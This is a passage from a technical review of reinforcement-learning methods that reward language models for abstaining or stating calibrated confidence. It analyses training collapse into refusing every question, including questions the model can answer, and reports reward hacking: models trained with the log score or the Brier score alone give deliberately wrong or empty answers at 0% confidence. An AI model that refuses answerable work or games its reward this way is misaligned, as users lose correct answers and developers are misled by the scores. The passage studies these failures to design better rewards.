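| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

At a reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen on 16%. The threshold was 50% for both models, which is just above Granite's accuracy before training (47%) and well below Qwen's (68%). The jump in Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% could be explained by its success probabilities being clustered between the two thresholds. Of the answers it gave up in that step, 44% had been correct.

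Jha and colleagues report that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. This is wrong for Granite, whose correct answers fell to 15% within that range and then to zero. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. Granite refused every question at a reward of 0.3, where the threshold for answering is 65%. At a reward of 0, it was right on 71% of the questions it answered (15 of every 21), which suggests that answering would still have earned more reward than abstaining at 0.3, but that is too few questions to be sure.

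### When a model never tries abstaining

The reward for abstaining had no visible effect on open-ended math problems. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on MATH with an abstention reward of −0.25 and got 66% correct answers, 34% wrong answers and no abstentions. They attribute this to insufficient exploration, and the abstention rate before training supports that explanation. The model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight samples contains an abstention, so the algorithm has almost no abstentions to reinforce. On the multiple-choice questions, where "I don't know" was a listed option, the model chose it 6.6% of the time before training.

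To get abstentions into the samples, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples that included them. They tried two versions:

- In the random version, they replaced 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", regardless of what the model knew.
- In the version based on R-Tuning, they replaced the answers to questions that the model had got wrong.

Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the ternary reward. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the random version gave 35% correct answers, 39% abstentions and 26% wrong answers on MATH. The R-Tuning version gave 21% correct answers, 44% abstentions and 34% wrong answers.

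The warm-up did produce abstentions, but the random version gave 31 fewer correct answers per hundred problems than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and only 8 fewer wrong ones. It is the better model only if the penalty for an error is more than 3.9 times the reward for a correct answer. Jha and colleagues compare it with the untrained model instead, which makes the tradeoff look much better.

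They attribute the weak result of the R-Tuning version to its high abstention rate after fine-tuning, about 60%, but that can't be the whole explanation. With an abstention reward of −0.95, the same procedure produced a model that abstained on only 5% of the MATH problems, yet it got just 25% right, about half as many as before any training. The fine-tuning had apparently reduced the model's mathematical ability as well as making it abstain. A model with such a low success rate should decline many problems, so the abstention rates of 44% at a reward of −0.5 and 96% at 0 may be reasonable responses to lost skill.

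The warm-up also changed how much the reward affected abstention. On MedMCQA, the R-Tuning version abstained on 4–8% of the questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1, whereas without the warm-up Granite's abstention rate went from 0% to 78% over most of that range. On MATH, the abstention rate still responded strongly to the reward after the same kind of warm-up. As a remedy, Jha and colleagues suggest reducing the share of abstentions in the warm-up to 10–30%.

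### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and stating the penalty in the question would be much simpler. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They told each model that it could answer "I don't know", that an error would lose it 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that it should maximise its expected reward. They also used a control prompt with no stated penalty.

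No model abstained on any of the 1,273 MedQA questions under any of the five prompts. Across these roughly 70,000 responses, error rates ranged from 6% to 36% depending on the model, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only at about 99% confidence or higher. Abstention also stayed close to zero on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In one response, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the problem was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

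GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Abstaining more was right, but the models answered only 24–74% of these questions correctly, so they should have declined nearly all of them at a penalty of 100.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did no better. The study varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models that included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. It used three question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many fields. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, and adding an instruction to base the decision on their own confidence made no real difference. At penalties of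 10 and above, all ten models in the main comparison scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam, although refusing every question would have scored zero. Neither study includes models released in 2026, so neither shows how current models behave.

Some prompts can override training that rewards any answer over none, but the number in the prompt can't. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows this with open models, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override such training. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which states a confidence threshold and gives an abstention that fraction of the points for a correct answer. A threshold of 75% corresponds to λ = 3. In half the experiment, an added line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions for 12 model versions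 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points, which shows that these models could abstain. The threshold had almost no effect, and without the line its effect was slightly in the wrong direction. A high abstention rate under a stated penalty therefore doesn't show that the penalty affected the model's decisions. A better check is whether the model ever abstains on a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. Without the added line, this happened on 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the model.

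Models may fail to adjust to the threshold because they can't estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. To test this, Moon gave each model its own earlier answer with a stated chance of being correct, and had it choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 50% and withholds it at 90%. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds, so it did not carry the rule over to them.

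There is some evidence that larger models respond more strongly. In a small test by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Training one model for many penalties

Training might teach models to respond to a stated penalty if they don't do so by themselves. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a range of 34 points across the five separately trained models.

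A model that ignores the stated penalty, λ, still receives a meaningful reward. Its expected reward falls linearly as λ rises, so training with random penalties is the same, on average, as training with their mean, 3.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 78%. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model with a fixed penalty of 3.6, and it scored slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. They suggest that the varying penalty acts partly as noise during training.

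The scores of the separate models show that adjusting to the penalty in the prompt could add little reward. Using the matching model for each of the five penalties gives an average score of 0.682 points per problem, while using the λ = 2 model for all five gives 0.654. A model that adjusted perfectly to the prompt would therefore earn about 0.03 points more per problem than one that always behaved as if λ were 2. This difference is a weak training signal compared with the variation between individual rewards, which range from 1 to −10. The signal would probably be stronger if more of the problems had success probabilities between 50% and 91%.

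Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a worse result with a similar design in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence reaches a threshold set by the user and refuses otherwise. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on a 2024 competition. The refusal rate did not change with t. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and there is no reason to refuse.

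Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training, but the choice of penalties may have made the problem worse. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5 and 99 when t is 0.99, and its average over all values of t is infinite. A model that ignores t would therefore do best, on average, by never answering. GRPO's division by the standard deviation dampens the largest penalties, which may be why the model kept answering some problems. A reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 2t − 1 for an abstention sets the same threshold for each t without the extreme values. With these rewards, a model that ignored t would face an average threshold of 50%, so it would have less reason to refuse everything. Wu and colleagues use this bounded form to derive a reward for stated confidence, the approach they tried next.

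Supervised training has had partial success. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using target decisions computed from the original model's estimated chance of being correct. When the training examples contained only the thresholds 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. With four thresholds in training, the answer rate fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because this version also saw more examples and Moon trained it only once. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question was enough to undo the learned behavior, and the model then answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%.

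## Why training can end in refusing every question

In the experiments above, the logic-puzzle model with λ = 20 and one of the Llama runs with λ = 1 ended up refusing every question. Both were trained with a ternary reward, and both could have scored higher, because closely related runs scored well above zero under the same rewards. To explain this, Che and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that as a model answers less often, the reward and the KL penalty both have less effect on how often it answers, and that losses on hard questions can push it into this state even on questions it can answer.

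### One question on its own

Che and colleagues treat answering as a single yes-or-no choice. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training adjusts. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −4.6 about 1% of the time.

An attempt at a question with success probability p earns m = (1+λ)p − λ points on average, and an abstention earns 0. The model attempts the question with probability σ(v), so its expected reward is σ(v)m. Gradient training changes v in proportion to the derivative of this reward, σ'(v)m. The factor σ'(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is largest, at 0.25, when the model answers half the time, and is close to σ(v) when σ(v) is small. Training therefore changes v very little when the model answers only once in a thousand tries.

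The KL penalty compares the current answer probability with the starting one, σ(v₀):

KL = σ(v) log[σ(v)/σ(v₀)] + (1 − σ(v)) log[(1 − σ(v))/(1 − σ(v₀))].

Its derivative with respect to σ(v) is v − v₀, and the chain rule multiplies this by σ'(v). If the penalty has weight β, the total push on v is

σ'(v)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The table shows the parts of this push for an easy question (p = 0.9) and a hard one (p = 0.2), with λ = 4.5, β = 0.001, and a model that initially answered 88% of the time.

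| Answer probability | σ'(v) | Reward push, easy | Reward push, hard | KL pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | +0.048 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | +0.113 | −0.85 | +0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | +0.0045 | −0.034 | +0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | +0.00005 | −0.0003 | +0.000001 |

Here, the KL penalty's pull weakens as the model moves away from its starting behaviour, because the factor σ'(v) shrinks faster than the distance v₀ − v grows.

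This alone doesn't produce wrong decisions. The factor σ'(v) is always positive, so it changes the speed of learning but not the direction. If every question had its own v, each would settle at v₀ + m/β, where the bracket is zero. That is 450 above the start for the easy question, which the model would always answer, and 3,400 below it for the hard question, which the model would never answer. Only questions very close to the threshold could settle on the wrong side. When Che and colleagues simulated a model with separate values of v, it made the ideal decision at every point they checked.

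### How hard questions silence easy ones

A language model computes all its decisions with the same parameters rather than having a separate v for each question, so an update from one question also affects others. Suppose half the training questions are easy and half are hard, again with p = 0.9 for the easy ones and p = 0.2 for the hard ones.

| Mean reward per question | λ = 1 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
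| Answering an easy question | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Answering a hard question | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| Answering everything | 0.10 | −1.48 |
| Answering only the easy half | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Suppose also that any update that lowers v by 1 on the hard questions lowers it by r on the easy ones, where r is between 0 and 1. While the model answers both kinds equally often, the net change in v on the easy questions at λ = 4.5 is proportional to 0.45 − 3.4r, which is negative whenever r exceeds 0.13. Even a modest r therefore makes the model less likely to answer questions that it gets right nine times in ten. At λ = 1, the net change is proportional to 0.8 − 0.6r, which is positive for every possible r.

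How far the model's answer rate on easy questions falls depends on r. The rate on hard questions falls faster, so their σ'(v) shrinks first and they gradually stop lowering the rate on easy ones. If r is small, this happens early and the decline does little harm. If r is close to 1, the model rarely answers either kind by the time the rate on easy questions starts to recover, and the recovery is slow because each update is now tiny.

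Che and colleagues analyse a more realistic version. Their simulated model receives a noisy signal of whether a question is easy and turns it into v using four adjustable numbers. At λ = 4.5 and with a strong signal, the ideal policy answers 46.9% of the questions. The trained model answered none when it always took the more probable of its two options. It also answered none with two weaker signals, for which the ideal rates were 25.9% and 3.5%. At λ = 1, the same model learned the ideal policy.

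### The conditions for collapse

In this analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that the model derives v from a common signal whose values lie in a fixed range. When Che and colleagues removed the bound, the simulated model eventually recovered the ideal policy.
- Answering everything loses reward on the training mix, so the average p is below λ/(1+λ).

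The third condition matters most in practice because the developer controls both the mix and the penalty. In the two-type example, the average p is 0.55, so the condition holds for any λ above 1.22. The condition is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. In the simulations, penalties up to 3.5 caused no lasting collapse, but at 4.5 the model could refuse every question for a very long time.

A stronger KL penalty could in principle prevent the collapse, but it would have to be far stronger than usual. The KL divergence between never answering and answering 88% of the time is only log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At λ = 4.5, refusing every question raises the mean reward by about 1.3 points, so it is the better option unless the KL coefficient β exceeds 0.61. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. Over a full response, the KL penalty can even favour refusing, because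 it also penalises changes in the wording of answers, and a model that refuses in its original words avoids that part of the penalty.

### Why the reward curve looks like progress

At λ = 4.5, the model in the two-type example starts with a mean reward of about −1.30. If its answer rate falls to 1% for both types of question, the mean reward rises to about −0.015, although the model has learned nothing about which questions to answer.

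The shape of this curve follows from the push on v. Suppose v is the same for all questions and the KL term is negligible. When answering is rare, σ'(v) is close to e^v, so v falls at a rate of 1.475e^v, and e^−v grows by 1.475 per unit of training time t. The answer rate is then about 1/(1.475t), and the mean reward, which is −1.475 times the answer rate, is about −1/t. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for their four-number model. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the reward approach zero faster, roughly as 1/t², until the answer rate drops to about 1/G, where G is the group size.

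Mean reward rises both when a model learns to abstain selectively and when it collapses into refusing every question. With selective abstention it becomes positive, reaching 0.23 in the example if the model answers only the easy half, but during a collapse it stays below zero. The reward per attempted answer also helps distinguish the two. In the simple case it stays at −1.48 throughout the collapse, whereas selective abstention raises it to 0.45.

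The most direct check is to track how often the model answers a fixed set of questions that it gets right when it has to answer. This requires some measurement of what the model knows, but only for monitoring, not as a training label. Tracking the size of the reward gradient also helps. If the gradient is near zero while the answer rate on those questions is low, training has stalled rather than finished.

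### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 4.5 on short trivia questions. The model's measured success rate was between 15% and 35% for 80% of the questions and at least 90% for the rest, so an ideal model would answer about a fifth of them. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the effective-penalty problem could not cause a collapse.

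The model had to begin each response with either an answer symbol or a refusal symbol, and the refusal symbol ended the response. This let the researchers read the probability of answering directly instead of estimating it from samples. They tracked this probability on 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group. They also forced the model to answer each of these questions 256 times to check whether it could still answer correctly.

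Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. The gradient from the reward had fallen to zero, and the gradient from the KL penalty on the choice between answering and refusing had fallen below 10⁻⁹.

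The control repeated each run with the same random draws but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, while keeping the KL penalty on them. The median answer probability on the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check. This is strong evidence that the rewards on hard questions caused the model to refuse easy ones. The evidence about the KL penalty's role is weaker, because no language-model run replaced the penalty with a version that keeps its strength.

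Grading errors could have made the mix look harder than it was, so the researchers checked 3,600 graded answers by hand. The grader had missed some correct answers, mostly to the hard questions. After correction, the average success rate was about 46%, still far below the 82% threshold.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B went through the same collapse in a single run but recovered. Before training, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Its median answer probability fell by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps.

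Most training runs would end long before such a recovery. The runs by Gao and colleagues, for example, used batches of 64 and lasted only 300 steps. Sampling makes recovery even harder, because when the probability of answering is 0.0001, a batch of 64 questions with eight responses each contains an attempted answer only about once every 20 steps.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but under conditions that favour it. Both models come from one family, and the researchers built the mix so that answering everything would lose reward. The forced first symbol also makes abstention a single choice before any work on the question, whereas an ordinary model can reason first and refuse in many different words. The full mathematical proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, because it assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters.

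### Why many ternary runs don't collapse

In studies by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, models trained with ternary rewards kept answering questions. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this is compatible with their theory. First, both studies used λ = 1, at which GRPO's division doesn't alter the penalty. Second, the training questions may have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering everything earned reward. Third, if answering everything did lose reward, a collapse into refusing every question would also make the reward curve rise.

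The published results allow a rough check of the second reason. In the table below, the first three rows come from Gao and colleagues, the next three from Wei and colleagues, and the last three from Mohamadi and colleagues. The third column gives the model's accuracy on attempted questions, measured before training in the first six rows and after training without a penalty in the last three. If this accuracy is below the threshold, answering every question probably loses reward.

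| Model and questions | Answering threshold | Accuracy on attempts | Answer rate after ternary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions, batches of 64 | 50% | 41% | 0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions, main result | 50% | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama, CRAG from memory | 50% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen, CRAG from memory | 50% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama, CRAG with retrieval | 50% | 53% | 76% |
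| Qwen, MATH, λ = 10 | 91% | 89% | 66% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA, λ = 5 | 83% | 50% | 7% |
| Qwen, logic puzzles, λ = 20 | 95% | 84% | 0% |

The explanation fits CRAG with retrieval, where Llama's attempts were right slightly more than half the time, but not CRAG from memory, where answering everything would have lost points. Both models kept answering there and ended with positive scores, 22.4 for Llama and 16.2 for Qwen. Those scores also rule out the third reason, because the mean reward stays below zero during a collapse. These are test results, and the training questions may have been somewhat easier, but Qwen's 39% is well below 50%.

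Accuracy is below the threshold in eight of the nine rows, but only two of those runs ended in complete refusal. This is consistent with the theory, which treats the condition as necessary rather than sufficient, but it makes the condition a poor predictor on its own. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that uses λ = 1, when it was launched in 2025. They infer that ternary training would initially push most of the others towards abstaining. Going by the table, models trained this way often remain well short of complete refusal.

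One possible reason is that models improve during training. If a ternary run on Natural Questions improved Llama as much as the binary reward did, while the model was still answering, its accuracy would pass the 50% threshold and the condition would no longer hold. The outcome then depends on whether accuracy rises enough before the model stops answering. When Che and colleagues let accuracy improve in their simulation, the model stopped answering long before that point. Its average success probability had risen by only 0.005, far short of the 0.27 it needed, because a model that rarely answers gets little practice at answering.

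Another possible reason is that reasoning makes the decisions for different questions less alike. The models on CRAG could reason before abstaining, whereas Gao and colleagues allowed no written reasoning and Che and colleagues made the model choose whether to abstain at the start. In the example above, reasoning would lower r. Reasoning doesn't always prevent collapse, since the logic-puzzle model reasoned at length and still collapsed at λ = 20.

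Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the many groups that contain only errors and abstentions. This explanation is compatible with the shared-parameter one and depends on it. If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering an easy question correctly, four attempts all fail in only about one of 10,000 groups, so most of the pressure to abstain must come from harder questions, through the shared parameters. Neither explanation accounts for why only the run with the smallest batches ended in complete refusal. Che and colleagues' results appear to have no independent replication or published rebuttal so far.

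### What each remedy changes

Adding easier questions raises the average p and can make answering everything better rewarded than refusing everything. With the two types above, the share of easy questions must exceed 43% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 4.5. At λ = 10, even easy questions alone would not be enough, because their success probability is below the threshold of 0.91. An easy mix also gives the model little practice at abstaining, as KARL's failure after training on easy questions showed. Starting with a period of rewarding correctness, as KARL does on half of its questions, raises p without changing the mix.

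Lowering λ works through the same condition, but it also lowers the confidence the model needs to answer, so a developer who wants answers only above 82% confidence would be training a different policy. Starting with a low penalty and raising it gradually might avoid this. By the time the penalty became severe, the model would already decline most hard questions, so they would have little influence on the easy ones. Che and colleagues don't test such a schedule.

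Reversing the KL penalty keeps it pulling the model back toward answering even when answers become rare. The usual version averages over responses from the current model, so it gives almost no weight to answers the model has stopped producing. The reverse version averages over responses from the starting model, most of which are answers. Its pull on v therefore approaches a constant instead of vanishing, which prevents the answer rate from reaching zero. In the fully shared example at λ = 4.5, however, this pull balances the push toward refusal at an answer rate of only 0.06% for β = 0.001 and 3% for β = 0.05. These rates keep some attempts in the samples but hardly make the model useful.

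A penalty on changes to the parameters themselves did better in simulation. With a medium or strong signal, the model came close to the ideal answer rate, but with a weak signal it still answered nothing. A bonus for varied behaviour, which developers often add to encourage exploration, has the same vanishing factor as the usual KL penalty and doesn't help.

Resampling doesn't help either. The groups that DAPO discards have no effect on the model, and the remaining ones push it in the same average direction as before. Che and colleagues show that the average push per generated response is the same with or without the filter. Each training step uses more responses, so the model ends up refusing every question in fewer steps. The KL penalty, which applies once per step, also has less influence per response.

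*To Answer or to Abstain* lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often. This could reverse the push towards refusal, but only while some samples still contain answers. The method also sets a base reward for each question from the success rate of a checkpoint trained without abstention. This amounts to a graded knowledge label fixed before training, which the ternary reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

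Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and learns to report its confidence. After training, the developer sets the confidence threshold below which the model abstains.

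## Rewarding a stated confidence with a scoring rule

Suppose a model always names a city when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, and adds a confidence q, as in "Miami, 30%". The grader compares the city with the reference answer as before, and sets Y to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward now depends on both Y and q, and the developer needs a formula that gives the highest reward on average when the model states its actual chance of being correct.

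### Proper scoring rules

An obvious formula deducts the distance between q and Y. If p is 0.3, the model loses 1 − q with probability 0.3 and q with probability 0.7, for an average loss of 0.3 + 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the model does best by reporting that its answer is certainly wrong. For any p above one half, the loss is smallest at q = 1, which reports that the answer is certainly right.

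The Brier score squares the distance, and this removes the incentive to exaggerate. Its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability gives the smallest average loss. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other stated probability gives a larger average loss. For the Willenborg question, the average loss is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.57 for stating 90%.

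The pressure to correct a wrong confidence also grows with the error, because the slope of the average loss is 2(q − p), whereas the pressure on a model that has almost stopped answering shrinks toward zero. Che and colleagues therefore expect confidence training to avoid collapsing into blanket refusal. Their argument assumes that training can adjust q smoothly, but a chatbot writes its confidence as text. If every sampled response says "100%", the algorithm has no other number to reinforce, so the problem of vanishing pressure could partly return.

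An answer such as "Miami" is either right or wrong, so p is the probability that it is right given the model's information. Training raises the model's stated confidence after a correct answer like "Miami" and lowers it after a wrong one like "New York". Among similar answers that the model can't tell apart as right or wrong, these increases and decreases balance when its stated confidence equals the fraction that are correct.

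### Adding a reward for correctness

The Brier score alone gives a model no reason to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the binary reward, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

Y − (q − Y)².

A correct answer earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | 0% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
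|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if correct | 0 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reward if wrong | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −1 |

If the model could state only 0% or 100%, this would be the ternary reward with λ = 1, because a confidence of 0% earns zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The values in between let the model accept a smaller reward for being right in exchange for a smaller penalty for being wrong when it is less sure of an answer.

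The expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². An honest model sets q = p and therefore earns p² on average, which increases with p. If the model's information makes Miami 40% likely and New York 35% likely, "Miami, 40%" earns 0.16 on average and "New York, 35%" earns 0.12, so the model should give the more likely answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% earns 0, which is never better than the average reward for an honest attempt.

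However, the reward for improving is larger when p is already high. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A binary reward adds 0.1 in both cases, so RLCR rewards a model less for small improvements on hard questions.

### Why log loss fails in the same role

Another well-known scoring rule gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, using natural logarithms. It is also strictly proper. The slope of its average in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. But adding 1 point for correctness, as in RLCR, gives an honest model an average of

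p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, and at p = 0.3 it is about −0.31. A certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The model would therefore earn more by saying, with 0% confidence, that Willenborg was born on the Moon than by giving its best guess and its true confidence.

With the log score, a correct answer can score less than a wrong one when the stated confidence q is low. At q = 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score keeps the incentive to be right only if this never happens, meaning that the penalty for a correct answer never exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by more than the correctness reward. For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the correctness reward of 1. For the log score, it is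 log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough for every q.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the log score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error was a perfect 0.00. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

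The failure didn't appear in training on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, where the log version answered 59.5% correctly and RLCR 62.1%. Deliberate errors probably offered little gain there because most answers had a high enough chance of being right.

### An average over ternary rewards

RLCR's reward also follows from the ternary rewards. Let a correct answer earn 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. An attempt is then worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average, so the answering threshold is t. Now suppose that a model states a confidence q, and a separate rule submits its answer whenever q exceeds t. To score q at every threshold at once, average the reward over all t from 0 to 1. The answer counts only at thresholds below q, so a correct one earns

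∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2.

Both are exactly half the RLCR reward.

This also shows why honesty is best. Each threshold t below q adds p − t to the expected reward. Answering gains points on average at thresholds below p and loses points at thresholds above it, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p.

Wu and colleagues derive the full RLCR reward in this way, starting from the rewards 1, 2t − 1 and −1. These are double the rewards above, shifted by an amount that averages to zero. Wu and colleagues had failed to train a model that adjusted to a threshold in the prompt, and the averaging removes the random threshold from training.

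The thresholds don't have to count equally, and different weights give different scoring rules:

| Weight on threshold t | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | q − q²/2 | −q²/2 |
| 1/(1 − t) | q | q + log(1 − q) |
| 1/(t(1 − t)), for t from ε to 1 − ε | log(q/ε) | log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) |

The weights in the middle row amount to averaging the rewards 1, 0 and −λ over t, with λ = t/(1 − t). The last row is a second reward that Wu and colleagues derive, shown before they rescale it. This log score keeps the incentive to be correct because it limits q to between ε and 1 − ε and includes a correctness reward of log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.01, the correctness reward is 4.6 points instead of 1.

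The choice of weights determines which mistakes in confidence are penalized most heavily. Suppose p is 0.9 and the model claims 99%. RLCR deducts 0.008 points on average, while the clipped log reward with ε = 0.01, rescaled to the same range, deducts 0.031. If p is 0.5 and the model claims 60%, RLCR deducts more, 0.010 compared with 0.004 for the log reward. A developer who cares mainly about the difference between 90% and 99% therefore gets a stronger training signal from the log reward.

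If a scoring rule gives no weight to a range of thresholds, it doesn't reward the model for accurate confidence within that range. Che and colleagues simulated a Brier reward that was flat below the threshold the developer planned to use. The learned confidence moved to that threshold, and decisions based on that confidence were no better than with the full Brier reward, and sometimes worse.

### How much weight correctness needs

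RLCR gives correctness the same weight as the Brier score. With a general weight α on correctness, the reward is αY − (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the model's stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct earns (α − 1)p + p² on average.

| Success probability | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (RLCR) | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
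| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With the Brier term alone, a calibrated model gains reward by getting worse at any question on which p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, it can gain 0.21 points by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63.0% to zero. It had learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

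Che and colleagues calculate that, at a fixed confidence q, the expected reward rises with p at the rate α − 1 + 2q. RLCR uses α = 1, so the rate is 2q, which is positive except at q = 0. If p is also zero, there is no incentive to raise the confidence either, and the model can stay there. In a group of sampled responses that all state 0%, a lucky correct answer earns no more than the errors, so RLCR can't reinforce it.

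Any α above 1 removes this flat point, and Che and colleagues recommend such a weight. The extra weight amounts to adding some binary reward, which encourages guessing in a model that can abstain but does no harm when the model answers every question. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. However, they used a simple trained function to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so these runs don't show whether the model could learn to write the number itself. RLCR's accuracy stayed close to that of binary training, which suggests that the flat point seldom matters in practice.

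### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two that contained the needed facts, to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation or adding a KL penalty.

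The comparison model received only the binary reward and had to state a confidence at test time. Another comparison added a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence gives no information about which answers are right. The last three columns are averages over six tests the models were not trained on.

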